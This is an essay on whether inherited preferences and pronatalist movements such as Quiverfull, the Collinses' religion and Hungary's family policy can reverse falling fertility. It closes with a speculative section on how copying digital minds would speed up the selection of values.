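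*The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* uses a genealogy covering more than two centuries. Family size correlated at 0.19 between siblings but at 0.00 between parents and children. People share about half of their genes with a parent or a full sibling, so the two correlations should have been similar if the same genes had mattered throughout. Siblings also grow up in the same home at around the same time. The result suggests that circumstances mattered more than genes, or that different genes mattered in different generations. Either way, selection would have had little lasting effect.

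Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, point out that if genes are the main cause of the link between parents' and children's family sizes, the link should strengthen as people gain more freedom to choose how many children they have. If upbringing is the main cause, it should weaken as fewer people grow up in religious or farming families with their own customs. In France, the link has weakened among people born since the mid-1950s, which favours the upbringing explanation.

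### Collins and Page's projection

Collins and Page kept the United Nations' method for countries where fertility is still falling from high levels, but changed it for countries where the decline is over. In those countries, the United Nations assumes that fertility moves towards a long-run average, with random ups and downs. Christopher Murray, whose institute publishes a rival forecast, told the Taipei Times (2020) that this assumption raises projected fertility in low-fertility countries to about 1.8 children per woman. He expects fewer than 1.5.

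In place of the long-run average, Collins and Page used the breeder's equation, which predicts how a trait changes when some parents have more offspring than others:

rise per generation = heritability × (average size of the families children grow up in − average number of children per woman)

Average family size is higher when averaged over children than over women, because a family with six children is counted six times and a childless woman is not counted. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce, which makes the difference exactly one child. If women average two children, the average child grows up in a family with three. With heritability set at 0.3, the middle of the usual range, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. Collins and Page divide a generation into six five-year steps, so each step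 adds 0.05 children.

| | United Nations' method | With inherited family size |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The 17 steps between 2010–15 and 2095–2100 add 0.85 children. This is nearly the whole difference for North America, so the projection for rich countries depends almost entirely on the heritability estimate. The equation also has no upper limit, so fertility would keep rising by 0.3 children in every later generation.

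Arenberg and colleagues object that the equation does not allow for changes in how many children people want. It implies that fertility always rises once the long decline is over, but this did not happen in rich countries over the past half-century.

It has not happened since, either. Collins and Page's method implies that North American fertility should be approaching 2.0 by now, but Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026) reports a record low of 1.6. An earlier forecast has also been wrong so far. In a working paper that First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* quotes, Collins and Oliver Richards proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a return to above-replacement levels.

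Collins and Page expected world fertility to be 2.21 at the end of the century. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) already puts it at 2.25. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility is now probably below the global replacement rate, which they put at about 2.2. Of the 236 countries they examined, they found that fertility was still falling in 219 and had levelled off in none.

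Selection may still be happening despite these errors, but other causes have clearly been stronger so far. Collins and Page warned that their projection assumes no new shocks or lifestyles that lower fertility.

### How strong is the selection?

Selection depends on how many more children people have for each extra sibling, whatever the reason. Collins and Page's equation implies 0.3 more children. Murphy's surveys suggest between 0.07 and 0.15, even though they capture the effects of genes and upbringing together.

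In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) measured the effect more directly, using data on more than 580,000 women in 40 developing countries. Vogl compared women's average fertility with what it would have been if their mothers had all had the same number of children. Where women averaged fewer than three children, unequal family sizes in the previous generation had raised fertility by about 4%. At 1.8 children per woman, a 4% increase is about 0.07 children, or a quarter of what Collins and Page expect.

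Vogl also found that the effect can be zero or negative when birth rates first fall. Before then, better-educated parents tended to have more children. Those children were also well educated and were among the first to have small families. In Bolivia, the effect rose from −3% among women born in 1945–54 to +6% among those born in 1975–83.

The recovery time depends heavily on the size of the effect. Starting from 1.6 children per woman, a rise of 0.3 children per generation would restore replacement fertility in about 50 years. A rise of 4% per generation would take about 200 years, and only if each generation kept the previous gains and nothing else lowered fertility.

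### New reasons to have fewer children

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled a population in which people inherit a preference from their parents but can only adopt a lifestyle they have seen. At the start, 80% would prefer a small family, but nobody around them has one. Once the first small-family lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The people who still prefer large families then have more descendants, and fertility recovers.

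Suppose that the 20% of women who prefer large families have 1.4 daughters each and everyone else has 0.8. The average is 0.92, so the population shrinks. If every daughter inherits her mother's preference, the average rises to 1.06 in two generations and the population grows again. But if new lifestyles lead about a third of the daughters from large families in each generation to have small families, the average stays at 0.92. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility may last if such lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

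Collins and Page reply that it gets harder over time for new lifestyles to lower birth rates. The families that are growing have already kept having children despite contraception, careers for women and higher incomes, so a new lifestyle would have to appeal to them in a different way. They concede that one might, and give very attractive virtual reality as an example.

Arenberg and colleagues looked for groups that have resisted the fall in family size. They compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30, using surveys from 48 mostly developing countries that account for about 60% of the world's births. The number fell in all but two countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a city, and the number fell in every group. Later childbearing can't explain all of this, because family size at older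 ages fell too.

This is strong evidence against the idea that today's high-fertility populations will stay that way. It is weaker evidence against Collins and Page, who also expect fertility to fall in countries that still have large families, and predict a recovery only afterwards. Rich countries provide a fairer test. In the United States, Arenberg and colleagues found that both religious and nonreligious women born in the 1970s had families about 20% smaller than their counterparts born in the 1940s.

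Selection has had longer to work in France than in any other country, because French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century. An opinion article in The Hill suggests that this is why French fertility is now high for Europe. *Low Birth Rates Won't Correct Themselves Genetically* replies that French fertility rose in step with family policy, and that different genes predict family size in different settings. Beaujouan and Solaz's figures for completed family size don't look like slow selection either. French women born in 1900 had 2.1 children on average, those born in 1930 had 2.65, and those born in 1970 had 2.0. Any effect of selection over more than two centuries has not been enough to keep French fertility above replacement.

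### Hanson's insular subcultures

Robin Hanson expects selection to work through groups that isolate themselves. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he argues that the world's dominant culture rewards professional success more than parenthood and reaches nearly everyone through the media. A group can escape its influence only if it has many children and keeps them from wanting to leave. Selection would therefore favour insularity as well as large families. Hanson thinks this is better than extinction but worries that much of what people value in today's culture would disappear.

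Hanson's later forecast is gloomier. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* quotes him as expecting the world's population and economy to shrink for several centuries, until "Amish-like insular fertile subcultures" rise. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds that he expects innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years. He now treats low fertility as one symptom of "cultural drift", in which cultures accumulate harmful norms because so little selects against them. He discusses this in a long interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

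High-fertility groups could plausibly become half of humanity within a few centuries. The Amish and Israeli Haredim together number about 1.8 million. If they kept growing by 3.3% a year while the rest of the world shrank by 1% a year, they would reach that share in about 200 years. If their women averaged four children instead of six, it would take about 320 years.

Hanson is less confident that inherited family size will raise birth rates in the rest of the population. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he is suspicious of the idea that selection will reverse the decline now, since it didn't do so in the Roman Empire or over the last few centuries. But Rome is a poor comparison if, as Collins and Page believe, family size was barely heritable before modern birth control, because selection would then have had little effect on it. One of them replied to Hanson that anyone who expects permanent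 decline must explain how culture can keep counteracting an effect that builds up over generations.

Hanson expects that even if the Amish or Haredim took over, their culture would also drift unless they limited change better or kept more variety. He would prefer new subcultures that keep most of today's values but experiment with family life, for example through home schooling or polyamory. One reader objected that he offered no evidence that polyamory raises birth rates.

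Other critics doubt that insular groups can stay both fertile and closed. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* found that birth rates have fallen in most of the religious groups Eric Kaufmann expected to grow, as they have for everyone else, with the Amish and Haredim among the few exceptions. High fertility also doesn't guarantee that a small community will grow. St. Marys, Kansas, a centre of traditionalist Catholicism, has more than twice the state's birth rate, but its population fell slightly between 2015 and 2020, perhaps because young people were leaving.

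Four-fifths of Haredi women have jobs, so such groups can't owe their high birth rates only to keeping women at home and poorly educated, as the critic who quoted Hanson's forecast thinks they do.

### What would settle the dispute

To test whether inherited family size will raise birth rates, researchers could count the women who have four or more children, then count how many of their daughters also have four or more. Dividing the second number by the first gives the retained growth factor of large families. If this factor stays above 1 generation after generation, large families should eventually raise the average family size. This test would be more useful than looking for a rise in a country's birth rate, which policy, immigration or a strong economy could also cause. Countries with good population registers could run the test as each cohort finishes having children.

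Murphy's surveys suggest that large families currently fail this test in most rich countries. People with five or more siblings averaged only 2.23 children. That would be the result if about one in ten had six children and the rest averaged 1.8. If women with large families have about 2.9 daughters each, the retained growth factor would be roughly 0.3, far below 1.

To support the genetic version of the claim, researchers would also have to find gene variants linked to larger families in many countries and show that they become more common from one generation to the next. If the variants that matter change whenever the economy or contraception changes, selection starts over each time. Collins and Page acknowledge that the relevant genes may already differ between countries.

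Hanson's forecast could fail even if large families passed both tests, because it requires closed groups to stay closed as they grow. The Amish have kept more of their children as their numbers have risen. But Out for Change found that 12.5% of people born into Haredi homes around 2000 had left, compared with about 7.5% of those born in the 1970s.

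## Pronatalist movements that aim to pass on a worldview

Some newer movements hope to gain influence through births, whereas the Amish and the Haredim probably don't have large families in order to outnumber anyone. The newer movements are part of pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, though many pronatalists have other aims.

A large part of pronatalism is about ageing and shrinking populations. Kevin Dolan, who organises the Natal Conference in Texas, made a typical argument in 2023 that the value of money and other assets depends on growth, and that population decline will make growth impossible. Hot Air's *Wut?* (2024) quotes him from Politico. On the left, Kristijan Fidanovski argues in Review of Democracy's *Progressive Pronatalism?* (2026) that social democrats should take up the issue. A pension system depends on children growing up to work and pay taxes, whatever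 they believe.

Other pronatalists want children who will carry on a religion, a culture or a national identity. This strategy depends on retention as well as fertility, because the extra births achieve little if the children grow up to reject what they were raised to carry on.

### Quiverfull

Quiverfull takes its name from Psalm 127, which compares sons to a warrior's arrows and blesses the man whose quiver is full of them. Quiverfull couples, mostly conservative American Protestants, reject birth control and let God decide how many children they have. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Quiverfull Timeline*, a scholarly profile, describes Quiverfull as an outlook rather than an organisation and notes that the people outsiders associate with it rarely use the word. These couples typically teach their children at home and believe that wives must submit to their husbands.

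The Quiverfull movement grew out of writing against feminism. Nancy Campbell launched the magazine *Above Rubies* in 1977, Mary Pride published *The Way Home* in 1985, and Rick and Jan Hess followed with a book about the "full quiver" in 1989. According to The Society Pages, Quiverfull authors told readers they could win the culture wars through numbers alone by having very large families and teaching their children to do the same. Type Investigations (2006) reported that Quiverfull mothers saw their children as an army they were building for God.

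Campbell called the womb "such a powerful weapon" in the NPR report *In Quiverfull Movement, Birth Control Is Shunned* (KPBS, 2009). She said her greatest impact was through her children and regretted having stopped at six.

Some fathers planned generations ahead. In *Introducing the 200 Year Plan*, Botkin assigns Christian fathers military ranks. A private has many children and educates them at home, while a corporal also trains them for Christian marriage and "multigenerational faithfulness". In *How to Construct a 200 Year Plan*, Botkin describes his own plan as a bequest that will help descendants understand "both God's mind and the mind of the patriarch".

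Two hundred years is about seven generations. If 85% of each generation stayed, as among the Amish, a line of descent would have about a 1 in 3 chance of staying faithful throughout. If 54% stayed, as among Americans raised as Latter-day Saints, the chance would be about 1 in 75.

### Could Quiverfull families take over?

NPR reported in 2009 that the Quiverfull movement probably included 10,000 families. Kathryn Joyce, a journalist who wrote a book about the movement, told NPR that adherents imagined what they could do in three generations if everyone had eight or twelve children. She said they talked of taking over both houses of Congress and reclaiming San Francisco for the faithful.

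Births alone would not get them close. If every couple had eight children, and all of them stayed and married within the movement, 10,000 couples would become 640,000 in three generations, or about 1.3 million adults. That is about 0.5% of today's American adults. With twelve children per couple, the share would be about 1.6%.

The plan makes more sense if "everyone" includes devout Christians in general. Christianity Today's review of Joyce's book quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who thought the devout could easily cause a demographic revolution within a generation or two. But most devout Christians do not have eight children, so the movement would first have to persuade them to have that many.

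The retained growth factor shows how much growth the existing families could achieve. The average family at one Michigan church had 8.5 children, according to NPR, but that church may have attracted unusually large families, so the table also shows the factor for six children per family. The calculation assumes that daughters who stay have as many children as their mothers did.

| Share of daughters who stay | Growth factor with 6 children | Growth factor with 8.5 children |
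|---|---|---|
| 85% (like the Amish) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 54% (like Latter-day Saints) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The Quiverfull movement could grow even if most daughters left it, provided that families average close to 8.5 children. With an average of six, the movement would need to keep 35% of daughters.

No one knows which row is closest to the truth. The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives no retention rate, and calculating one would be difficult. In Homeschoolers Anonymous' *A Quiverfull of Definitions*, a writer whose parents used "classic quiverfull rhetoric" can't say whether they counted as Quiverfull. Many home-schooling families have more children because of these ideas but still use birth control. General surveys don't help much either because, as Times and Seasons points out, most American surveys put all families above a certain size, such as four children, into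 a single category.

A movement that relies on large families to spread its faith must also pass on the practice of having them. A daughter who stops at three children may remain a conservative Protestant, but she has dropped the practice that was supposed to spread her parents' religion. Quebec's Catholics similarly kept their religion but stopped having large families.

Twin studies suggest that parents may often pass on their religion without passing on the attitudes and behaviour that go with it. *Can we influence the values of our descendants* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on a study of more than 7,000 Australian twins. Identical twins were no more likely than fraternal twins to share a religion, and both kinds usually did, which points to upbringing rather than genes. But Caplan concludes that parents have little effect on religious attitudes and behaviour. Because most twins grow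 up in fairly ordinary homes, these studies may understate the influence of parents who control their children's schooling and social lives.

Some members have left. Vyckie Garrison left in 2008 with seven children and started No Longer Quivering, a website that supports other women who leave. She had little training for paid work, and her former community shunned her. Adults who grew up in home-schooling families have set up similar sites. The accounts on these sites are good evidence of why people leave but not of how many do, since contented members have little reason to contribute.

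The movement also lost several leading figures within a few years. Doug Phillips admitted to an inappropriate relationship with a woman and resigned in 2013 from Vision Forum, which had published Campbell's book and sold home-school materials. The organisation then closed. Bill Gothard, whose institute supplied lessons to many of these families, resigned in 2014 amid accusations of sexual abuse. In 2015, the television channel TLC cancelled *19 Kids and Counting*, a show about the Duggar family, after revelations that the eldest son had molested several girls.

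Much of Quiverfull's growth before then seems to have come from persuasion. In both families NPR profiled, parents had changed their minds as adults. Kelly and Jeff Swanson had not wanted children when they married, and Seth Huckstead had had a vasectomy, which he later reversed. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says Quiverfull families also spread their ideas through home-school networks, where other conservative families adopt them in whole or in part.

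Researchers can only now begin to measure how many of the movement's children keep its views as adults. The Swansons' eldest, for example, was 15 in 2009 and would be about 32 today. A survey of people raised in such families could measure how many still reject birth control and how many children they have.

### The Collinses' invented religion

Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who previously worked in venture capital, are trying to design a culture that embraces technology and whose children stay in it. Baxter (2026) reports in *Pronatalism is Desperate to Recruit Women Into its Bizarre Reality* that they have five children and that Simone had chosen an embryo for a sixth by September 2026. They are raising the children in their own religion, which they call Techno-Puritanism.

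In *Reversing the Fertility Collapse*, Collins says his family didn't choose an existing religion because birth rates are falling in almost all of them, and the exceptions either restrict technology or keep their members poor. He fears that groups that shun technology will eventually dominate unless other people learn to combine large families with modern technology. The Collinses' religion teaches that in a million years or so, humanity will become something closer to God than to people today, and that this being is already guiding us from outside time. It teaches that believers therefore have a duty to expand human potential, including by genetic means. Collins says the family is "testing a hypothesis" and presents the religion as one experiment among many.

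Collins and Collins (2023) described their method at the first Natal Conference. They said a culture should be attractive enough that grandchildren love it too. They recommended building schools that reinforce the culture, businesses that give its members opportunities, and ways for young people to find spouses. They thought parents should "annotate" outside ideas instead of hiding them, since children will meet these ideas online anyway. Parents would do this by presenting the arguments against their way of life first and explaining what is wrong with those arguments.

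Their main rival is the "urban monoculture", their name for the secular culture of modern cities. They argue that it has too few children to replace itself and survives by recruiting children from other groups. This is a version of the argument that low-fertility values will run out of recruits, and it has the same weakness, which is that groups that seem to resist recruitment today may not always do so.

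The Collinses cite the Amish as proof that rewards work better than threats. Amish retention has risen, and the Amish offer their young people a secure life with good prospects of marriage. But they also shun baptised members who leave, end schooling at 14 and speak their own language at home. The Collinses want to match Amish retention without most of the barriers that may produce it. They have since moved slightly towards isolation by taking their children out of school, and they expect AI to replace much of formal education.

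### Can an invented culture keep its children?

The retained growth factor doesn't account for the fact that siblings can't marry each other. In a religion with only one family, each child has to find a spouse from outside who is willing to raise children in the religion. If only one child does, the religion survives in a single household, so it needs at least two to gain households. Collins recognizes this problem and is trying to build a network of families with different religions who would share a school system, summer camps and a marriage market.

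The best evidence for his view comes from the Haredim. Their families grew as the ideal of full-time study spread, and for a time fewer people left as the community closed itself off. People can therefore redesign a culture quickly and keep more of their children in it. But Haredi leaders started with an established religion and a large community that already had schools and plenty of potential spouses.

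Old religions are also a biased comparison for new pronatalist movements, because most religions that failed to keep their children in the faith in their first few generations have disappeared. The Amish retention rate shows what a successful group can achieve, so it is a poor guide to what the founder of a new group should expect. Robin Hanson's hope for new fertile subcultures faces the same problem.

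The Collinses will not have useful results for decades. Their eldest child is six, and most Americans who change religion have done so by 30, so nobody can say with much confidence until about 2050 whether even this child has stayed in the religion. Whether the religion is "inter-generationally durable", as the couple put it, depends on grandchildren who may not reach 30 until the 2080s.

One reader of Collins's essay asked why a new religion was needed, since ordinary Christians can teach their children to value parenthood. Collins answered that old traditions have not protected most Christians from falling birth rates. That is true, but it doesn't show that a new tradition will do better. By his own account, hardly any religious group in a rich country has kept its birth rate above replacement while embracing technology and being economically productive.

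### The Natal Conference

The Natal Conference brings religious pronatalists together with people from the technology industry. The first, held in Austin in December 2023, drew about a hundred people. Kearns (2025) counted roughly 200 at the second, in March 2025, where tickets cost $1,000 and a few protesters held signs comparing natalism to Nazism.

Legal Theory Blog's *Oberman on the Pronatalist Problem* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Oberman, a law professor, who calls the partnership between pronatalism's technology wing and religious conservatives an "alliance of convenience". In her account, the technology wing wants higher fertility, while religious conservatives want more marriages and larger families. Embryo selection is an obvious source of conflict, since the Collinses practise it and the Catholic Church opposes IVF, which it requires.

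Malcolm Collins sees these differences as a strength. He told the first conference that he was heartened to see traditionalist Catholics, atheists and ultra-Orthodox Jews there, because groups with different goals could still defend one another's right to raise children as they wished. The second conference, whose speakers included Caplan and the demographer Lyman Stone, had support from mainstream evangelicals. Daily Citizen, a publication of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, recommended the conference and said its purpose was simply to make sure humanity can sustain itself.

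The people at these conferences are far too few to change the population through their own children. If 200 people and their descendants multiplied as fast as the Amish, they would take roughly 300 years to reach 1% of today's US population. Any influence they have soon must come from persuasion and policy. Baxter likewise describes pronatalists as a small constituency whose importance comes from their political allies.

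### Hungary

Viktor Orbán, who became Hungary's prime minister in 2010, made higher birth rates a national goal. In his 2019 state of the nation address, he said that Western countries relied on immigration, whereas Hungarians wanted Hungarian children. Elrod (2023), in *A demographic ice age*, sees this kind of politics as combining pronatalism and nativism.

Hungary's total fertility rate rose from about 1.25 in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021. It has since fallen back towards its early-2010s level, according to Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Babyboom ist vorbei* (2026). Gaál's *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows* (2026) reports only 5,802 births in October 2026.

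Orbán has now lost office, but Janebová's *Maďarská demografická avantgarda a její omezené výsledky* (2026) notes that the new government is continuing to support families. Népszava's *Dermesztő augusztusi adatok* (2026) reports that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, expects Orbán's party to blame him for the latest figures. That would be unfair, because the children born this autumn were conceived before he took office.

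The number of births is a poor measure of Orbán's policies too, because it depends partly on how many potential mothers were born decades earlier, which payments cannot change. Portfolio.hu's *Mihez képest nincs több gyerek?* (2026) attributes more of the fall in births to the shrinking number and changing ages of women who could have children than to fertility.

Malcolm Collins claims that Hungary spent 5% of its GDP on raising fertility in one year and achieved a rise of only 1.6%. A single year's change is a bad test of the policy, and fertility rose much more over the decade. But the policy can't be credited with all of that rise, since the economy also affects births, and some couples may have had children earlier instead of having more. Fertility later fell, as one would expect if earlier births explained part of the rise.

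Quebec's payments to parents were also followed by a brief rise in fertility and then fewer births. Money seems to affect births somewhat, but it did not bring fertility back to replacement level in either Hungary or Quebec.

This is a serious failure for a government that wants to preserve a national identity. Even at the peak of 1.6 children per woman, Hungary's retained growth factor was at most 0.76. At that rate, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, even if every child stayed and felt Hungarian. Teaching the language and culture to immigrants, as Quebec does, would add members without more births, but Orbán rejected this approach.

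General birth incentives do not favour one set of values within a country. If they raise everyone's birth rate equally, selection between conservative and liberal Hungarians stays equally strong. Births also change the electorate too slowly to protect a government. When Orbán lost power in 2026, the oldest children born under his policies were about 16 and could not yet vote.

### Criticisms and replies

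Critics object that these movements raise birth rates by limiting women's choices. Oberman argues that American pronatalists have so far done little except make contraception less trusted, more expensive and harder to obtain. Kim (2026), in *The Heritage Foundation’s Troubling “Pro-Natalist” Agenda*, makes a similar charge against a conservative think tank that blames feminism for falling fertility.

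Malcolm Collins told the first conference that he would rather make people want children than sabotage contraception. He thinks daughters will want to become mothers only if motherhood looks like an amazing job. Misty Huckstead, whom NPR profiled with her husband Seth, loves having babies and believes it is the proper role for women. Mary Pride rejects "Biblical Patriarchy", a stricter teaching that gives fathers extensive authority over their daughters.

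These replies are more convincing for the first generation than for the second. Huckstead adopted her beliefs as an adult, but in the strictest families, a girl's education focuses on domestic work, and she stays in her father's home until she marries through a process he directs. She may be content with this, but she has had much less chance to choose anything else.

The second common charge is that pronatalists care mainly about white or genetically favoured children. *Have More Babies than You Can Afford* (2026), from the abortion-rights group Reproaction, says the movement just wants more white Christian babies. HOPE not hate, a British anti-racist group, went undercover and reported links between the Collinses and far-right activists. The Austin Chronicle's *Eugenics Controversy Looms Over Natal Conference at UT’s AT&T Center* (2025) objected to speakers who promoted genetic selection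 and racist pseudoscience. Ms. Magazine's *‘Babies Are Good. More Babies Are Better’* (2023) quotes Dolan himself as saying that pronatalism and eugenics are "very much aligned".

The Collinses reply that they want many different cultures to survive, and Malcolm argues in an essay that ethnic groups speed up their own extinction when they restrict immigration. This somewhat distinguishes their position from Orbán's nationalism, but it doesn't answer the charge of eugenics, because in the same essay Malcolm worries about "dysgenic effects" and welcomes the prospect of groups like his increasing a genetic advantage in IQ.

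Critics also say that these parents treat children as means to an end. Talk of weapons, arrows and armies invites this objection, as does describing a family's religion as an experiment. The Collinses' parenting has also drawn criticism. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* reports that a Guardian journalist saw Malcolm hit their two-year-old across the face for misbehaving.

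But parents can have a child partly to serve a cause and still love the child for its own sake. Nearly all parents also try to pass on some values. A better test is whether they leave their children able to reject those values. Garrison's difficulties after leaving show how hard it can be for someone with neither qualifications nor friends outside the group. Parents who want high retention have a reason to keep leaving difficult. The Collinses plan to rely on rewards instead, which would avoid much of this objection if they kept to it.

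## How copying digital minds would strengthen selection

Parents who want to pass on a worldview have to raise each child for about two decades before they learn whether the child will keep it. A digital mind, which runs as software, could be copied in minutes, and the copy would start out fully grown with the same values. This could make selection far stronger than it is among humans. How much stronger depends on the computers and money available and on who controls the copying.

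### What a copy is

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the parameters and enough computing power can run a second instance that responds in the same way. If the system has a memory of its past work, whoever copies it can include that memory or leave it out. An AI's values, as the term is used here, are the goals and priorities that consistently guide what it does, whether or not it is conscious.

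The other kind of digital mind is a whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain. The introduction to Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes how engineers would make one. They would scan the brain to record its cells and connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. Hanson explained in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that someone would copy an emulation by reading out its current state and writing it into a second computer. The two minds would begin with identical memories, then diverge as their experiences differed.

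*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Either way, the copy counts for selection as one more mind with the original's values.

### What copying changes

Selection strength depends on five quantities, and copying changes them all.

| | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Time between generations | 25 to 30 years | The time it takes to copy a file and find a free computer |
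| Descendants per generation | Rarely more than about ten | As many as there are computers to run them |
| Values passed on | 85% of Amish children stay Amish | All of them, at the moment of copying |
| Cost of raising a new mind | Two decades of care and schooling | Hardware, plus a share of the original's training |
| Who leaves no descendants | A minority of adults | Possibly almost everyone |

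Shorter generations speed up selection even if nothing else changes. Suppose one group leaves 20% more descendants than another in every generation, and nobody switches groups. The first group needs about 25 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That takes about 700 years if generations last 28 years, but about two years if they last a month. Bostrom (2004) suggests in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the number of uploads (emulations) could double in days or less, because copies do not have to grow up first.

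Digital minds could also differ much more than humans in how many descendants they leave. Even the Swartzentruber Amish average only 10.4 births per woman. If 1% of digital minds left 1,000 copies each and the rest left one each, those 1,000-fold copies would make up 91% of the next generation.

More faithful inheritance makes less difference when a value already passes reliably from parent to child. If every Amish child stayed Amish, instead of 85%, Amish growth per generation would increase by less than a fifth. But parents pass on most values much less reliably than the Amish pass on being Amish. Family size, for example, passes only weakly from parents to children. A copy would inherit the original's preference about family size, along with its politics, sense of humour and attitude to risk. Selection could then act on values that human parents mostly fail to pass on.

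Copying removes most of the cost of raising a mind. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites an estimate that raising an American child to 18 costs $216,000 to $252,000. A copy of a trained worker could start work immediately. Training the original might be expensive, but Hanson told Gizmodo that employers would need to recover only the training cost divided by the number of copies. If training cost $1 million, 100,000 copies would bring that to $10 per copy.

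A copy could borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Careers compete with raising children for people's time, but a digital mind's success at work would pay for more copies of it.

Finally, a few minds could leave nearly all the descendants. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a digital person who makes hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then keeps the most successful one and copies it many times. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses how such trials could be run on thousands or millions of copies, using the best performers as templates for the next generation.

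However, deleting a copy changes the mix of values only if the copies differ. The Age of Em predicts that most emulations at any given time will be "spurs", copies that end or retire after a task lasting a few hours. If thousands of nearly identical copies remain, ending one spur doesn't remove any of the population's values. Counting deletions would therefore greatly overestimate the strength of selection.

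### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson gives the most detailed account of selection by copying. The account begins with one contract lawyer who exists as software and has no strong feelings about having copies. An investor offers to lend a copy the price of its hardware. The lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living.

Each new copy of a contract lawyer competes with the others and pushes down their wages. Copying continues until wages reach the lowest level the copied lawyer will accept. Most lawyers may refuse to work for so little, but a few willing ones are enough to supply the copies. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

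In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends this to a whole economy, assuming competitive markets and little regulation. People create emulations to fill jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware. Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. The economy doubles about every month, largely because factories can produce workers as quickly as other equipment. Hanson bases this estimate on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass and on how growth has sped up through history. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, says today's economy doubles about every 15 years.

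Choosing a thousand people out of 8 billion would itself be severe selection, since only one person in 8 million would found a large clan. Much of the result could be due to luck. In 1994, Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every type of job, because the earliest uploads would have the most experience. Their tastes and political opinions would spread along with their work habits, much as the weekly day of rest spread with large families in the farming example.

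Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the evidence for it. Hanson's order of events also looks wrong now. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. AI has advanced rapidly while human brain emulation remains hypothetical, so the first digital minds that people copy on this scale will probably be AIs.

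This undermines Hanson's portrait of a society descended from a thousand humans much more than it undermines the argument about copying. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applies a similar argument to any software that can replace human workers.

### Months instead of centuries

Among the Ohio Amish, the strict Andy Weaver group outgrows the more lenient New Order by 2.6% a year. At that rate, by the odds rule, a group needs about 177 years to go from 1% of a population to half. A type of digital mind that doubles in number relative to its rivals every month would make the same gain in less than seven months.

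| How fast one type gains on its rivals | Selection strength, per year | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year (strict and lenient Amish) | 2.6% | 177 years |
| One doubling every 100 months | 8.3% | 55 years |
| One doubling every 10 months | 83% | 5.5 years |
| One doubling a month | 832% | 6.6 months |
| One doubling a day | 25,300% | 6.6 days |

The monthly doubling in the table measures a clan's growth relative to the others, whereas Hanson expects the whole economy to double every month. If every clan grew at that pace, their shares would never change. To gain a doubling a month on the others, a clan would have to double twice a month while they doubled once.

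A clan that grew 10% faster than the rest would need five and a half years to go from 1% to 50% of the population. But The Age of Em predicts that the era of emulations may last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it. In two years, the clan would reach about 5%.

Digital minds may also experience much more time than humans do over the same period. Hanson expects a typical emulation to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so less than seven months of selection would feel like 550 years to it, leaving a great deal of time for persuasion.

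Hanson argued in 1994 that copying passes values on so reliably that ideas picked up from others would have even less influence on which values spread. His conclusion is doubtful if minds also argue and change their opinions a thousand times as fast. The conversion rate needed to explain the worldwide decline of Christianity relative to the unaffiliated would rise from about 2.7% a year to 2,700%, more than three times the selection strength of a monthly doubling. The Amish rate would rise from 0.6% to 600%, slightly too slow to outweigh that selection.

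Persuasion could therefore still outweigh copying among fast minds that mix freely, but it would have much less effect on spurs, which exist for only a few hours.

### When computers are scarce

Copying can't outpace the supply of hardware for long. Bostrom expects that if uploads reproduced without limit, their numbers would grow faster than the economy, and their average income would fall until frequent copying became impossible.

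Selection can continue after the population stops growing, because one mind can take another's place. Suppose the number of computers is fixed and some become free each month. Suppose also that a mind of type A is twice as likely as a mind of any other type to leave a copy on a free computer. If type A makes up a fraction x of the population, it gets 2x/(1 + x) of the free computers. When it is 1% of the population, it gets about 2% of them.

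| Computers that become free each month | Time for type A to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| All | 6.6 months |
| Half | 12 months |
| 10% | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 44 years |
| None | Never |

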